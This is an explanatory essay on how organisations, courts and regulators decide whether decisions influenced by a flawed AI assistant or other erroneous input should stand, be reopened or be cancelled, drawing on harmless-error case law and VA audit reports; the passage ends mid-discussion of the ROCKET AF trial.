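# When a Flaw in an AI Assistant Should Void the Decisions It Touched

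## What does it mean for a flawed AI assistant to affect a decision?

Public offices, courts, hospitals and companies give their staff AI systems that summarise files, extract figures from documents or recommend a result, and leave the decision to a person. Sometimes the organisation later learns that the system had a flaw, a defect, accidental or deliberate, that made some of its outputs wrong or untrustworthy. By then staff may have signed thousands of decisions with those outputs in front of them. These are affected decisions whether or not the flaw changed the result, and someone has to decide which should stand, which need review and which the organisation should cancel. No law or standard settles this for AI in general. Courts, drug regulators and auditors do have rules on materiality, the point at which an error is serious enough to require a response, and an organisation with a flawed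 system has to borrow from them.

In a hypothetical case, a benefits office uses an AI assistant to read applicants' documents and state each applicant's monthly income. An official sees that figure, checks the other requirements, and signs a decision to grant or refuse benefits. After six months, a staff member notices that the assistant has been misreading one kind of payslip. Most employers print the month's pay at the foot of the page, but a few print the total for the year so far. The assistant treated that total as a month's pay, so these applicants appeared to earn more than they did. The office can correct the software quickly, but it still has six months of signed decisions on file.

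### From the flaw to the harm

The flaw harms an applicant only if it produces a wrong output, that output changes the decision, and the changed decision leaves the applicant worse off.

Most applicants never sent the kind of payslip that can cause the error, and the assistant's figure for them was right. It was also right for some who did, because in the first month of the year the year-to-date total equals the month's pay. The output effect is the difference between the flawed system's output and the output a sound version would have given in the same case, and for these applicants it is zero.

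The decision effect of a flaw is the difference between the decision the official took and the one they would have taken had the assistant's output been sound. An inflated income figure has no decision effect if the official checks the payslip and corrects the amount, if the applicant lives outside the district and is ineligible anyway, or if the inflated figure is still below the limit. Even when a flaw changes the decision, the harm can vary. If a supervisor catches a wrongful refusal before the first payment is due, the applicant loses little, but another applicant with the same refusal may wait for months and fall behind on rent.

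A similar case occurred in the US veterans' benefits system. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), a review by the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), examined software that searched veterans' records for blood pressure readings and listed them on a summary sheet. The software followed fixed rules and was not a language model, but an official read the sheet and then rated the disability, much as in the invented office. Of 60 sheets, 28 had duplicate, incorrect or missing evidence, and 16 of the 60 decisions were wrong. VA OIG attributed the wrong decisions mainly to unclear guidance rather than to the faulty sheets. The guidance included an email saying that a single blood pressure reading could be enough, although the department's manual required three at a disability examination.

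In one case, though, the sheet seems to have changed the decision. A veteran had three readings from the same day, but the sheet showed only two, one of them high enough for a larger award. The official apparently relied on those two and granted an increase that the full set did not support. Another sheet dated a reading 1902, decades before the veteran was born, and listed oxygen levels as blood pressure. An official might notice errors like these, but nothing on the sheet would show that a reading was missing. When the inspectors raised the incorrect decisions with the project's leaders, the leaders said they would have to find out whether the automation or the staff had caused them.

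### What would have happened otherwise

A flaw in an AI assistant changed a decision if the same official, working on the same file, would have decided differently with a sound output. We can only infer what the official would have decided, because they can't redo the case with a corrected output and no memory of the first attempt.

F is the output the official saw, and S is the output a sound system would have given. D(F) and D(S) are the decisions that follow from each, with 1 for a grant and 0 for a refusal. The output effect is the difference between F and S. The decision effect is D(F) − D(S), which is −1 if the flaw turned a grant into a refusal, +1 if it turned a refusal into a grant, and 0 if it did not change the decision. The office has D(F) in the signed decision and F in its logs, if it kept them. It can often recover S by rereading the payslip, but it can only estimate D(S),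 for instance from experiments or from the other evidence on file.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in selective college admissions. It uses a comparison of the same form to study how showing a more favourable algorithmic prediction, rather than a less favourable one, affects the decision for a given applicant. The definition does not require anyone to know the correct decision. This is useful because whether a flaw changed a decision is a separate question from whether the decision was wrong. An official who misunderstands the rules may refuse an eligible applicant whatever the assistant reports. A flaw can also lead to a correct decision by luck, as when an applicant has hidden a second job and the inflated figure is close to their true income.

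A different comparison, easily confused with this one, is between the decision with the assistant and the decision with no assistant. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) sets out that comparison for randomised trials. The experimenter shows or hides a recommendation, a person decides, and the recommendation can affect the patient or claimant only through that person's decision. The paper then sorts decisions by whether they match the recommendation when the person sees it and when the person does not. An "always aligned" decision matches in both cases, and a "never aligned" decision matches in neither. A "yielding" decision matches only when the person sees the recommendation, and a "contrarian" decision matches only when the person does not.

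An office deciding whether to buy an assistant should compare its officials' decisions with and without one, but that comparison can mislead when judging a flaw. Suppose an assistant misreads a payslip and the official refuses the claim, but the official would have made the same mistake working alone. The assistant looks harmless because the claim would have been refused either way. But a sound assistant would have shown the correct income, and the official might well have granted the claim, so the flaw may well have changed the result. The office could reply that applicants have a right only to a correct decision, not to a sound assistant, but this applicant did not get a correct decision either.

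The way officials respond to an assistant also changes as they use it. Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect of seeing a tool's advice for the first time from "habituation", the further effect of having had it on every earlier decision. An official who opened every payslip in the first week may have stopped by the sixth month. If so, the same misreading does more damage later in the period. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials in their review dealt with this kind of change.

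### Responses, tests and mistakes

An office that doubts a past decision has more choices than keeping it or cancelling it:

- It can leave the decision alone, ideally with a note on the file about the flaw.
- It can correct the reasons. The result stays and the applicant gets a new letter with the right income in it.
- It can reopen the decision, which means that an official examines the file again while the old decision stays in force.
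- It can set the decision aside (American lawyers also say "vacate") and decide again. The old decision loses its legal effect and the claim is pending until there is a new one.
- It can cancel the decision for good. This suits a penalty or a repayment demand that had no basis. It does little for a refused applicant, who needs someone to decide the claim properly.

Correcting the reasons for a decision can matter even when the outcome stays the same, because those reasons can affect later disputes. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers a system that granted benefits to survivors by fixed rules and without any official, so it is similar to the invented case but not an example of it. The evidence supported most of the roughly 8,100 grants, but in at least 8,000 of them the decision document or the letter had a legal or procedural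 defect. Notices for at least 7,000 left out findings in the survivor's favour, which bind VA officials in later reviews unless strong evidence overturns them. A survivor could therefore receive the right money and still not learn of a finding that could help in a future dispute.

Reviewers can use two basic tests to judge whether an error should void a decision. Under an outcome test, a reviewer voids the decision only if the error might have changed the result or, in versions that are harder to satisfy, probably did. For example, under Article 46 of Gesetze Bayern's *BayVwVfG*, the Bavarian statute on administrative procedure, a breach of procedure, form or local jurisdiction does not by itself justify annulment if it obviously did not influence the decision on the merits. Under an integrity test, the reviewer voids the decision because something corrupted the process, whether or not that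 changed the result.

Under an outcome test, the applicant who lived outside the district is still refused. A defender of the integrity test would answer that the applicant had a right to an official who considered the true facts, and that a signature on a document with a false income does not satisfy that right. There is also a practical case for the integrity test, since the outcome test depends on D(S), which nobody observed, and the office that made the mistake usually holds most of the evidence about it. The integrity test avoids that guesswork, but it requires someone to decide which defects are serious enough to corrupt the process.

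In the survivors' claims, the number of decisions voided would depend heavily on the test. An integrity test that counted every legal defect would void nearly all the grants, though the evidence supported most of them. An outcome test that considered only payments would reach only the decisions with improper payments, which VA OIG estimated at 2 percent or more, and would leave thousands of defective letters unchanged. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) warns that setting aside everything a large AI system touched could affect millions of people, many of whom the flaw never reached, and leave them in uncertainty while the agency reviews the files. It suggests that sending the matter back while the decisions stay in force may be better, although a court may still have to set them aside if the system systematically denied benefits to eligible people.

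Wherever the office puts its threshold, it will undo some sound decisions, which would have been the same with the right income, and keep some unsound ones, which the flaw changed. If slight suspicion is enough to void a decision, few unsound ones will remain, but more people with a proper grant will have to prove their case again. If the office demands strong proof, those people will keep their grants, but more wrongful refusals will stand. Better evidence reduces both kinds of mistake, which is a good reason to reread the payslips before arguing about thresholds. Reopening a sound decision takes some staff time and perhaps worries the applicant, while cancelling it can stop somebody's income. So an office can sensibly reopen a decision on weaker evidence than it would need to cancel one, with the exact levels depending on the consequences.

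### How an assistant differs from a careless clerk

Human officials also make mistakes, sometimes a great many. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) describes an official in Philadelphia who authorised about 85,300 claims in three years, averaging under five minutes each, compared with about 21 minutes for colleagues nationally. The inspectors sampled 32 decisions from one six-month batch and found at least one error in 27 of them, though many of the errors were only procedural. In 31 of the 32, the official had opened only the narrative explaining the proposed decision, and in the other, the official had opened nothing.

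So volume alone does not distinguish the assistant, and a signature does not prove that anyone reviewed the file. In U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs*, Robert Orifici, VA's deputy chief information officer, offers the usual defence of AI assistance, assuring members of Congress that a trained employee, not AI, decides every disability claim. Even if true, this does not establish what the employee looked at. VA staff told Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, that an automated claims tool makes mistakes that can lead to errors or to delayed or denied benefits.

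One difference between an AI assistant and a human official is that the assistant repeats the same mistake. The Philadelphia official missed an invalid signature on one claim, an unanswered request concerning sleep apnea on another and a wrong processing code on a third. The survivors' system left the same kinds of information out of nearly every decision. An analyst reported in April 2020 that its decisions did not list all the evidence. Staff closed the report that month, and VA OIG found the same omission in decisions from 2023 and 2024. In the invented office, every misread payslip pushes the applicant's income upwards, so the errors do not cancel out over many files. Repetition does make the errors easier to trace, because the office can search for the payslips in question but has no way to search for the files a clerk handled on a bad afternoon.

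An assistant may also write the explanation for a decision. Caputo notes that language models can give plausible reasons that did not drive the output, or cite evidence that is not in the record. If the benefits assistant drafts the refusal letters, a reviewer who opens a file to learn why the official refused will find the assistant's account of the reasons, which makes some of the best evidence about D(S) less reliable. Thomas (2026), the chief scientist of Congress's audit agency, adds in the testimony *VA Disability Benefits* that the opacity of generative AI could make it harder for users and VA itself to detect errors. VA is exploring such systems for tasks that include preliminary adjudication.

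In principle, rerunning software gives better evidence of what happened than a clerk's memory does. An office that has kept the faulty version can run every old file through both that version and a corrected one, and so find the output effect in each case. But software gets replaced, and the old version may be lost. VA had already changed its blood pressure software between the inspectors' two samples (the revised version did no better, with 17 of 30 sheets deficient, against 11 of 30 before), and it is moving survivors' claims off the platform that produced the defective letters. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each system that records its versions, tests and monitoring. An office without such a record has to rely on whatever outputs it happened to store, and if it stored none, it may not know what its officials saw.

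## When do courts let a decision stand despite an error?

An appeal court that finds a mistake in a trial has much the same problem as the benefits office with its misread payslips. The judges know the verdict and what went wrong, but they cannot hold the same trial again without the mistake. Courts have worked on this problem for about two centuries, mostly in cases with juries, who give no reasons for their verdicts. An organisation that borrows one of the courts' rules needs to know why they adopted it.

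### Why appeal courts stopped reversing for every error

English judges once upheld judgments simply because they thought the result was right. After an 1835 case, *Crease v. Barrett*, they came to reverse almost any judgment that contained an error, as Wetmore recounts in *Harmless Errors Are Harming Our Courts’ Integrity* (2026). English law did not allow a second trial after a reversal, so a guilty person could go free because of a procedural error. Parliament tried to stop this with statutes in 1873 and 1907, but neither changed much. In the second, it told judges to dismiss a criminal appeal if "no substantial miscarriage of justice" had occurred.

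American courts allowed retrials, but they reversed just as readily. In 1908 the Missouri Supreme Court threw out a conviction because the indictment lacked the word "the" before "State". In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court cited that ruling as perhaps the most notable case of excessive technicality and described the criminal trial of the period as "a game for sowing reversible error in the record". A lawyer who expected to lose could provoke mistakes and use them to win a new trial.

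In 1919 Congress told federal courts to disregard technical errors that did not affect the parties' "substantial rights", and by the late 1920s some eighteen states had similar laws. Lawyers call an error harmless when the reviewing court accepts that it did not affect the result enough to justify undoing it. The reform meant that witnesses did not have to go through a second trial because of a missing word, but it made judges' work harder because they now had to estimate an error's effect. Justice Wiley Rutledge, who wrote the opinion in *Kotteakos*, warned that a rule that looks technical "may embody a great tradition of justice".

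### Three tests for the same mistake

The hardest test for a prosecutor to satisfy comes from the case of Ruth Chapman and Thomas Teale, who stood trial in California for robbing, kidnapping and killing a bartender. Neither testified, and the prosecutor repeatedly urged the jury to hold their silence against them. California law allowed such comments at the time, but they violated the defendants' constitutional right to remain silent. The state's highest court upheld the convictions anyway because it saw no miscarriage of justice.

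In *Chapman v. California* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that some constitutional errors can be harmless, but only if the prosecution proves beyond a reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the verdict. The prosecution carries the burden because it benefited from the error. The Court reversed Chapman and Teale's convictions despite reasonably strong evidence because, without the prosecutor's comments on their failure to testify, "honest, fair-minded jurors might very well have brought in not-guilty verdicts".

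When an error breaks an ordinary rule but not the Constitution, federal courts use the more lenient test from *Kotteakos*. Simon Brown, a broker, helped borrowers get government-insured home-improvement loans with false applications. Prosecutors charged 32 people with a single conspiracy, although the evidence showed at least eight separate schemes with little in common except Brown. The trial judge told the jurors they could use one conspirator's acts as evidence against all the others. An appeals court thought the defendants were so plainly guilty that the mistake did not matter.

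The Supreme Court disagreed. Rutledge wrote that appeal judges must consider the error's effect "on the minds of other men, not on one's own". They uphold the conviction if they can say with fair assurance that the error did not substantially sway the verdict. They overturn it if the error did, or if they are in "grave doubt", which the Court explained in *O'Neal v. McAninch* (1995) as a nearly even balance in the judge's mind. Rutledge refused to set one burden of proof for every error. Someone who complains of a technical error has to show that it did harm, but if an error naturally tends to cause harm, the side defending the verdict has to show why it should stand. In federal criminal appeals today, the government normally has the burden if the defendant objected at the trial.

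Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), a defendant who blames the result on a bad lawyer has a harder time. The defendant must show that the lawyer's work was unreasonable and that there is a "reasonable probability" that the result would have been different without the lawyer's errors. The Court did not give a number for this probability. It can be lower than "more likely than not", but it must be more than "some conceivable effect" and enough to "undermine confidence in the outcome". The Court placed the burden on the defendant partly because the government is not responsible for defence lawyers' mistakes and cannot prevent them.

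These tests differ in who has to persuade the court and in what effect the error must have had. An error can contribute to a verdict, or even influence it substantially, without changing it, because jurors may rely on a piece of evidence even when they would have convicted without it.

Suppose a man stands trial in a federal court for burgling a post office. A clerk who glimpsed the burglar identifies him, and the police have found stolen stamps in his van, which he says he bought at a market. The jury is also wrongly allowed to hear that he once said he knew the back door did not lock. On appeal, the judges think this remark may well have strongly influenced several jurors, who had no other explanation of how he got in. But because of the stamps, they think there is only about a one in twenty chance that the jury would not have convicted him without it.

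- If a detective got the remark by questioning him after he had asked for a lawyer, the error is constitutional and the prosecution must satisfy *Chapman*. It cannot prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the remark contributed nothing, so he gets a new trial.
- If a neighbour repeated the remark in court after hearing it only from a friend, and the defence objected, the error breaks the ordinary rule against hearsay and *Kotteakos* applies. The judges are in grave doubt about the remark's influence, so he gets a new trial here too. Had the police also found the post office's keys in his pocket, the judges might have said with fair assurance that the remark hardly mattered.
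- If his own lawyer carelessly let the neighbour's remark in without objecting, he has to satisfy *Strickland*. One chance in twenty is unlikely to count as a reasonable probability, and the conviction stands.

The jury heard the same words in every version, so an organisation cannot borrow a test by its wording alone and must also check whether the reason for the burden of proof fits. A benefits office chose its assistant, could have tested it and holds the logs, while the applicant may not know that the assistant exists. The reason for putting the burden on the prosecution in *Chapman* therefore largely applies to the office, while the reason for putting it on the defendant in *Strickland* does not apply to the applicant. But a refused benefit is less serious than a prison sentence, and Rutledge counted "what is at stake" among the things a court should weigh. If the office had to rule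 out every reasonable doubt, it might also have to decide nearly every doubtful file again.

The exact wording of the test may not matter much. In *Strickland*, the Court expected the difference between "reasonable probability" and "more likely than not" to change the result "only in the rarest case". Wetmore reports that scholars have found little difference in how courts apply the various harmless-error tests.

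Judges must also decide whose reaction they are estimating. Under *Kotteakos* they consider the jury that heard the case. Under *Strickland* they assume a reasonable and conscientious decision-maker and ignore the particular judge's habits, because, the Court said, a defendant has no right to "the luck of a lawless decisionmaker". The decision effect concerns the official who signed. If that official grants nearly every borderline claim but refused one touched by the flaw, the flaw probably changed the result, though a stricter colleague would have refused anyway. An office that follows *Strickland* would ignore the official's generosity. Its standard would treat applicants alike but give a less accurate estimate of what the flaw did.

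### What the error did, and whether the person was guilty

Judges who apply these tests are supposed to ask how the error affected the verdict, but Wetmore argues that they have gradually shifted to asking whether the defendant was guilty. They read the remaining evidence, find it overwhelming and call the error harmless, although the Supreme Court said in *Kotteakos* that deciding guilt is not an appeal court's job. The Court itself departed from this in some later opinions, asking whether a jury would clearly have convicted without the tainted evidence.

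Wetmore's evidence comes from people whom DNA tests later cleared. Of those whose appeals produced written decisions, 32 percent had a court call an error harmless at some point, and 16 percent had a court accept a claim as valid but refuse relief because the error was harmless. This happened to Christopher Tapp, who was convicted in Idaho in 1998 of a rape and murder. An appeal court agreed that the police had taken several of his statements in violation of his rights, but found the error harmless, partly because he had repeated his admissions in later interviews. In 2019 another man, whom investigators had found through genetic genealogy, confessed to the crime.

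Tapp's case also shows how a court can count the same mistake twice. The later admissions looked like separate evidence of guilt, but they came from the same series of interrogations. Wetmore makes the same point about suggestive line-ups early in an investigation, which can shape everything the police collect afterwards. AI systems can create this problem too. If a fraud check uses the benefits assistant's inflated income figure and flags the applicant, a reviewer may treat the flag as independent support for the refusal. The reviewer has to exclude any evidence the flawed output influenced before weighing the rest.

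One good reply to Wetmore is that an exoneration proves that the jury convicted the wrong person, but not that a particular error led it to do so. James Tillman spent sixteen years in prison for a rape in Connecticut before DNA cleared him. The state's highest court had said that a mistake in the jury instructions, if there was one, would not have changed the outcome. Wetmore concludes that the errors at the trial contributed to the conviction, but the jury may have believed the victim's mistaken identification, in which case it would have convicted whatever the judge told it. Another reply is that the figures leave out guilty defendants, so they cannot show how often a finding of harmless error is wrong. Wetmore accepts that retrials are costly, especially when the defendant is probably guilty, and that judges who find it harder to call errors harmless may become less willing to find errors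 at all.

As a compromise, Wetmore suggests sending doubtful cases back for a hearing on the error's effect. Wetmore also discusses asking jurors to record on a form, after the verdict, how much the disputed evidence mattered. An office could do something similar far more easily by having officials note which documents they relied on each time they sign a decision.

An appeal judge who decides that a defendant was guilty takes over the jury's work, but the benefits office has the legal power to decide eligibility, so an official can reread the payslip and decide the claim again. The risk is that someone will look briefly at the file, think the applicant was probably ineligible anyway and leave it closed. The applicant then gets a second refusal without notice, reasons or a chance to answer.

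### Errors that need no proof of effect

For a few errors, US courts apply something close to an integrity test. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished these structural errors from trial errors. Structural errors affect the framework of the trial and require reversal without proof that they changed the outcome. Trial errors happen while the jury is hearing the case, and judges can weigh them against the other evidence. The defendant in *Fulminante* was a prisoner who had confessed to a murder after a fellow inmate, secretly an FBI informant, offered to protect him from other prisoners. The Court treated the coerced confession as a trial error and applied the *Chapman* test, but found that the error was not harmless.

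In *Chapman*, the Court listed coerced confessions among the errors that could never be harmless. In *Fulminante*, it held that judges could weigh their effect and find them harmless, even though few kinds of evidence influence a jury more than a confession. By the same reasoning, an AI error is not structural just because it was persuasive.

In *Weaver v. Massachusetts* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court gave three reasons why courts overturn some convictions without proof that the error affected the verdict. First, sometimes the right protects an interest other than an accurate verdict. Defendants who represent themselves often do worse than they would with a lawyer, so a judge who refuses to allow it may not have harmed the defence, but has still taken away a choice that belonged to the defendant. Second, sometimes nobody can measure the effect. If a judge wrongly excludes the lawyer a defendant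 has chosen, an appeal court would have to imagine the trial that lawyer would have run, which the Court had earlier called a "speculative inquiry into what might have occurred in an alternate universe". Third, some errors, such as denying a poor defendant any lawyer, always make the trial fundamentally unfair.

By these reasons, the misread payslip looks like an ordinary trial error. It gave an official one wrong number, which a reviewer can correct and weigh against the rest of the file. An assistant that chose which documents the official saw, or drafted the whole assessment, is harder to classify because it may have influenced every later step. Missing logs also make the effect hard to measure, but the office could have kept them, whereas the effect of excluding a defendant's chosen lawyer is hard to measure however good the court's records are. The office's failure to keep logs is a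 reason to make it bear the burden of proof, but a weaker reason to cancel every decision.

*Sullivan v. Louisiana* (1993), which Wetmore also discusses, is a closer parallel. A trial judge had given the jury a faulty definition of reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court reasoned that the jury had therefore never reached a valid verdict of guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so there was no verdict whose causes an appeal court could examine. The same argument applies to an official who signs whatever the assistant proposes without opening the file, like the Philadelphia official in the veterans' benefits system. If the law requires a person to decide, one can argue that nobody did, so it makes no sense to ask how the wrong figure affected the official's judgment. The argument depends on evidence of what the official did, and it fails if the official checked the file and missed the mistake.

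Even a structural error does not always lead to a new trial. In *Weaver*, officers closed the courtroom to the public for two days of jury selection because it was full of potential jurors. The defence lawyer did not object, and nobody raised the closure on the first appeal. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that the closure would have meant automatic reversal if the lawyer had done both. Kentel Weaver instead raised it years later as a complaint about the lawyer, and lost seven to two. According to SCOTUSblog's case summary, *Weaver v. Massachusetts*, he had shown neither a reasonable probability of a different outcome nor a fundamentally unfair trial. This penalty for lateness would be hard to justify against people who could not have objected earlier because the organisation had not told them about its AI system.

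Courts can also take a middle course and presume harm for a whole category of errors. In *Strickland* the Court presumed harm when the state interferes with a defence lawyer's work in certain ways. Such interference is harmful so often that checking each case is not worth the effort, and it is easy to identify and easy for the government to prevent. Lawyers' ordinary mistakes get no such presumption because they are too varied to sort by how likely they are to matter. A recurring software flaw can often be sorted this way. The benefits office could presume harm wherever the misread payslip moved an applicant from below the income limit to above it, but allow evidence that the applicant was ineligible for another reason.

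### When a government agency makes the mistake

A benefits decision comes from an agency, not a jury, so the closest American law is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how courts review federal agencies. The Act requires courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action, but adds that "due account shall be taken of the rule of prejudicial error". The legal scholar Nicholas Bagley explains in *Remedial Restraint in Administrative Law* (2017) that this clause was meant to bring the ordinary harmless error rule into administrative law. The Supreme Court did not use it to decide an agency case until 2007.

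The Court first discussed the clause in *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), which involved two veterans who had received defective notices from the Department of Veterans Affairs. The notices should have explained what evidence their claims needed and who would obtain it. A lower court had presumed that such defects were harmful unless the department proved otherwise. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption and held that the person challenging an agency's decision normally has to show how the error caused harm. One veteran lost because he had not said what further evidence a proper notice would have led him to find.

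Requiring the claimant to show harm is fair when the claimant knows best what is missing, but much less fair when only the agency has a record of what its software showed the official. In *Sanders*, the Court also warned against rigid rules and said that some errors are harmful on their face, so a court could follow the decision and still expect the agency to produce its logs.

Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. A judge who excuses an error because the agency would have refused the claim anyway therefore comes close to making the decision for it. As a result, many judges send a case back to the agency for almost any error. Bagley calls this practice "remedial purity" and thinks it often goes too far.

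One of Bagley's examples is the Obama administration's programme to defer the deportation of certain unauthorised immigrants. A court blocked it because the government had not first invited public comment in the way the statute requires for new rules. Yet the public had argued about the programme for months, and the government had answered objections at length. Bagley doubts that a formal comment round would have added anything, and notes that the administration did not even argue that the error was harmless.

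Defenders of the strict approach reply that agencies will cut corners if they expect courts to forgive them. Bagley answers that nobody knows how much court rulings change agencies' behaviour, so a strict rule rests on guesses just as a flexible one does. But most of Bagley's argument concerns general rules, which attract lobbyists, newspapers and public debate. A single applicant with a wrong income on file has no such attention to make up for a faulty procedure. The complaint that courts cancel too many decisions is therefore weaker for individual refusals, where an official can often correct the mistake by reading one more document.

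In 2025 the Supreme Court moved somewhat toward Bagley's position in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, a case about companies that wanted to sell flavoured e-cigarette liquids. The Food and Drug Administration had told applicants that their plans for keeping the products away from young people were important, then refused the applications without assessing those plans. The agency argued that the plans would have made no difference because it had already found similar ones inadequate. A lower court had left almost no room for that argument. The Supreme Court said the lower court had read an earlier decision too broadly and told it to reconsider the question. The justices acknowledged the tension between the *Chenery* approach and the prejudicial error clause but did not fully resolve it.

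The other case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, concerned a federal board's approval of a railway in Utah and the environmental report the board had relied on. The Court found no fault that justified cancelling the approval. It added that even a deficient report would not necessarily require cancellation unless there was reason to believe that the agency might reject the project after adding what was missing. This outcome test is hard for a challenger to meet. The case involved a statute that requires agencies to study environmental effects but not to choose the greener option, so it is weak authority where the missing or false fact decides whether someone qualifies.

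#### Sending a decision back without cancelling it

A court can also tell an agency to correct its work while the decision stays in force, which American lawyers call remand without vacatur. In *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), a uranium processor challenged how the nuclear regulator had divided up its annual fees. The federal appeals court in Washington found the regulator's explanation inadequate but left the fees in place. It considered whether the defects were serious enough to cast doubt on the agency's choice, and how much disruption a cancellation would cause if the agency might later reach the same result. The regulator might still be able to justify the fees, and cancelling them would have forced it to refund money it could probably never collect again.

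Both considerations carry over to the benefits office, but they lead to different results for grants and refusals. If a grant stays in force, the recipient can keep paying the rent while an official reviews the decision, whereas an applicant whose refusal stays in force has nothing and bears all the hardship of a slow review. That risk is real, because agencies have drawn heavy criticism for not acting on such orders. Some judges also think that courts may not leave unlawful decisions in force, since the statute says that they "shall" set aside unlawful action. Bagley answers that the prejudicial error clause authorises the practice, though a court could accept that answer for trivial defects and still doubt it for serious ones.

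#### England's "highly likely" rule

English courts have less choice. Section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, which Parliament added in 2015, applies to judicial review, the procedure for challenging public bodies in the High Court. The court must refuse a remedy if it appears "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant would not have been "substantially different" without the conduct complained of. It may make an exception for reasons of exceptional public interest. Before the change, judges generally refused a remedy on this ground only if the same result was inevitable. The word "obviously" in the Bavarian statute sets a stricter test for the authority than "highly likely" does.

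Suppose a judge is 85 percent sure that an applicant would have lost even with the correct income on file. In England, that may well be enough to refuse a remedy. It would not meet the prosecution's burden in *Chapman*, because a 15 percent chance of a different result is a reasonable doubt, and the applicant's loss would hardly be obvious in the Bavarian sense. An organisation that says it will reopen decisions "where the flaw may have affected the outcome" has not chosen among these standards.

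Critics of the English rule object that judges have to predict how an official would have decided, the same objection found in *Chenery* in the United States. In the 2020 litigation over a third runway at Heathrow, the Court of Appeal warned judges applying the rule not to drift into deciding the merits (the Supreme Court later reversed the judgment on other grounds). The prediction is most reliable when a fixed rule settles the result, as with an applicant who lives outside the district. It is much less reliable when the official has to judge credibility or need, and in those cases an assistant's summary can also influence the decision without leaving a trace.

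### Aidid's threshold for arbitrary AI errors

These rules all developed in response to human mistakes. In *Harmless AI Error*, Aidid (2026) argues that criminal courts need a more specific standard for AI because its errors differ in kind from human ones and can be hard to anticipate or even detect. A large language model, for example, converts words to numbers and back, which is nothing like how a detective reasons. Judges may misjudge how much harm such an error did, or overlook a constitutional violation because it looks like a technical fault. Aidid proposes an "AI error threshold" that uses arbitrariness to separate errors that suit ordinary harmless error review from those that need scrutiny close to that for structural error.

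The misread payslip would probably count as an ordinary error. Its cause is easy to understand, and the office can search for the affected files and correct the figure. The proposal is more persuasive when a model produces a made-up income for someone who sent no payslip, and a different one each time the office runs the file. The office cannot find similar cases by searching for a type of document, and rerunning the software does not show what the official saw. The decision also rests partly on a made-up figure, which is a wrong in itself under an integrity test.

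An error can have an arbitrary cause and still have an effect that is easy to measure. If the invented income is far below the limit and the office refused the claim because of the applicant's address, the invented figure changed nothing. None of the reasons in *Weaver* depends on how strange an error's cause was. A tired typist who enters a random number also makes an arbitrary error, and courts would not treat it as structural.

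The word "arbitrary" also has two meanings. It can mean random or, to lawyers, without rational justification. A system that always marks down applicants from one neighbourhood is arbitrary only in the lawyers' sense. Its errors are predictable, and they may do more damage than scattered made-up facts because they fall on the same people each time. A threshold that covers only random errors would miss this system, while one that covers every unjustified output would catch most AI errors, including the payslip.

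A rule about the burden of proof, taken from *Chapman*, might better address Aidid's concern about detection and explanation. An organisation that could not reproduce or explain an output would have to prove that the output did no harm. Decisions would be void without proof of effect only where the decision-making itself had failed, such as when an official decided nothing or someone had rigged the system. Deliberate deception has its own line of cases on false testimony, including *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025). Treating random errors as structural would be far more disruptive. If a model invented a figure in one file out of a hundred and the office could not tell which, the office would have to cancel all hundred decisions or leave the affected applicant without a remedy.

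## How do drug regulators judge a trial whose data are flawed?

Drug regulators approve a medicine when they conclude that its benefits outweigh its risks, and that conclusion often rests on one large trial. When someone later finds a flaw in the trial's data, regulators ask whether the conclusion still holds after allowing for the flaw. This is an outcome test, but regulators have an advantage over appeal judges because they can remove or adjust the doubtful records and recalculate the result.

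### Which flaws count

Under Article 52 of the EU Clinical Trials Regulation, the sponsor, usually the company behind a trial, must report a "serious breach" within seven days of learning of it. A breach of the regulation or of the protocol, the trial's written plan, is serious if it is likely to significantly affect either a participant's safety and rights or the reliability and robustness of the data. Enrolling patients without their consent would normally qualify even if every measurement was correct, so the definition includes something like an integrity test. Because a likely effect is enough, sponsors have to report before anyone knows whether the result changed. A report leads authorities to look into the trial but does not by itself cancel anything. The definition fits defective equipment less well, because staff who use a faulty meter exactly as the protocol instructs may not have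 breached anything.

In January 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and industry associations, completed ICH E6(R3), the current international guideline on running trials. Under it, sponsors should decide at the planning stage which data and procedures matter most for protecting participants and getting a reliable result. They should check those most closely and, where it helps, set limits in advance on acceptable error. A meter that determines patients' doses, for example, needs far more attention than the spelling of an address. A benefits office could likewise decide, before it switches on an AI assistant, which outputs can settle a claim, and make sure it logs at least those.

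### A faulty meter in the ROCKET AF trial

ROCKET AF began long before either rule applied, but it shows in unusual detail how regulators account for a flaw. The trial compared rivaroxaban with warfarin, the older standard drug, in more than 14,000 people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to clots and strokes. About half took each drug. Bayer and Johnson & Johnson developed rivaroxaban and sell it as Xarelto.

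Warfarin is hard to dose, so doctors regularly measure how slowly a patient's blood clots, on the INR scale, and adjust the dose to keep the value between 2 and 3. The patient risks a clot if the value is too low and a bleed if it is too high. The trial's doctors used a portable meter called INRatio, which tended to read too low. A doctor who saw 1.8 when the true value was 2.5 might have raised the dose of a patient who needed no change. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) explained that such errors could have caused extra bleeding in the warfarin group and made rivaroxaban look safer than it was.

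The meter could distort treatment in only one of the two groups. It displayed a code instead of the reading so that doctors wouldn't learn which drug a patient was taking. When doctors entered the code into an automated system, it returned the real reading for patients on warfarin and an invented one for patients on rivaroxaban, whose doctors then adjusted a dummy pill. Too much warfarin also prevents some strokes, so the same error could have made rivaroxaban look less effective at preventing them.

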